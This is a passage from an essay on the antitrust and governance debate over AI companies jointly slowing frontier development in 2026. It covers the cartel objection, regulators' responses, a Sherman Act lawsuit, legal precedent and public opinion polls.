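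The outside evaluators who started work at Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn are the most concrete result so far. They can report on whether a company follows its safety practices, but they have no power over how fast it develops AI.

### The cartel objection

Critics such as Doctorow and Horowitz warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies (cited in Fudenberg and Koh). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to sell shares, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf doubts that an industry should regulate itself, especially if the leading company is in charge.

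A limit on speed could protect the leaders by keeping the companies in their current order and letting them all spend less on research without losing customers to each other. If it came with expensive audits, small companies might be unable to afford them. Companies can therefore want a slowdown for the money alone. The two firms in the patent race described earlier would have earned more by agreeing to slow down, even though their invention was harmless.

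But that doesn't show whether the danger is real. A slowdown that prevented a disaster would also save the companies money, so a proposal can be good for both Anthropic's shareholders and everybody else. Some of the support is hard to explain as an attempt to protect a lead. Altman and Musk backed the idea even though, by Karpf's account, Anthropic was beating OpenAI. Meta employees also signed the July letter. All of these companies could still gain from a rule that kept newcomers out.

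Officials in the Trump administration were unconvinced. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which protects competition, to have certain conversations about safety. Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

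The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By then, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that Law360 describes as broad, unlike the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" but don't oppose all cooperation, and they propose a structure for safety talks until the government takes the lead.

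### What antitrust law allows

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. They argue that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want an injunction and three times their losses in damages.

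*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response two days later, that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, as the acceptance. The day after Altman's response, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In the plaintiffs' view, Amodei's remark about needing a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk.

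Those statements prove that the companies talked, but not that they agreed to slow down or that any of them slowed down. Two companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. The plaintiffs would also struggle to show how much better their subscriptions would otherwise have been, since AI was improving faster than ever that summer.

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it. Other benefits count for much less. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that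 Congress had chosen competition and that a private group couldn't override that choice on the grounds that competition was unsafe.

This is a serious obstacle to a private agreement on speed, because AI companies would make much the same argument as the engineers did. The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, and under the 1978 ruling the companies might lose even if those fears are sincere.

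Carmakers have also been accused of agreeing to a slowdown that hurt the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that for more than a decade they had agreed not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. A pact to pace AI would resemble that alleged agreement, since rivals would be holding back a technology together. But delays in exhaust equipment meant dirtier air, while slower work on AI capabilities could give safety research time to catch up. A court or regulator can't tell the two kinds of agreement apart without judging how dangerous the technology is.

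The companies' best reply is that a safety agreement need not cover prices. Gan supports treating standards for safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Limits on research could even free computing power to serve customers. But speed is one of the main ways AI companies compete, and it has brought customers better quality and lower prices. An agreement that only slowed research could therefore leave customers paying more for a given ability, even if the companies never discussed prices.

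Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Companies that share test results or agree on how to measure a danger can still compete on everything else. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance limit the damages they might owe. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That dispute was still unresolved in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could handle an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities or special protection was needed.

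Companies can avoid most of the problem by asking the government for a common rule. American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for a law that would reduce competition, and the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit say they don't object to the companies seeking regulation. A law would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pact. But a law wouldn't satisfy critics who fear that the leading companies would write it to suit themselves.

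The details of a limit would show whose interests it served. A limit meant for safety should loosen when outside evaluators find that safety work has caught up, and it should leave small companies free to sell systems too weak to be dangerous. A cartel would want the limit to last and to cover newcomers from the start. Nobody could apply this test to the 2026 proposals, because none had yet set a number.

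### Opinion polls

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said development was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. These polls measure public opinion, not the effect of racing on safety or prices. Someone who wants slower progress may be worried about jobs or electricity bills and have no opinion on whether competition among developers is to blame.
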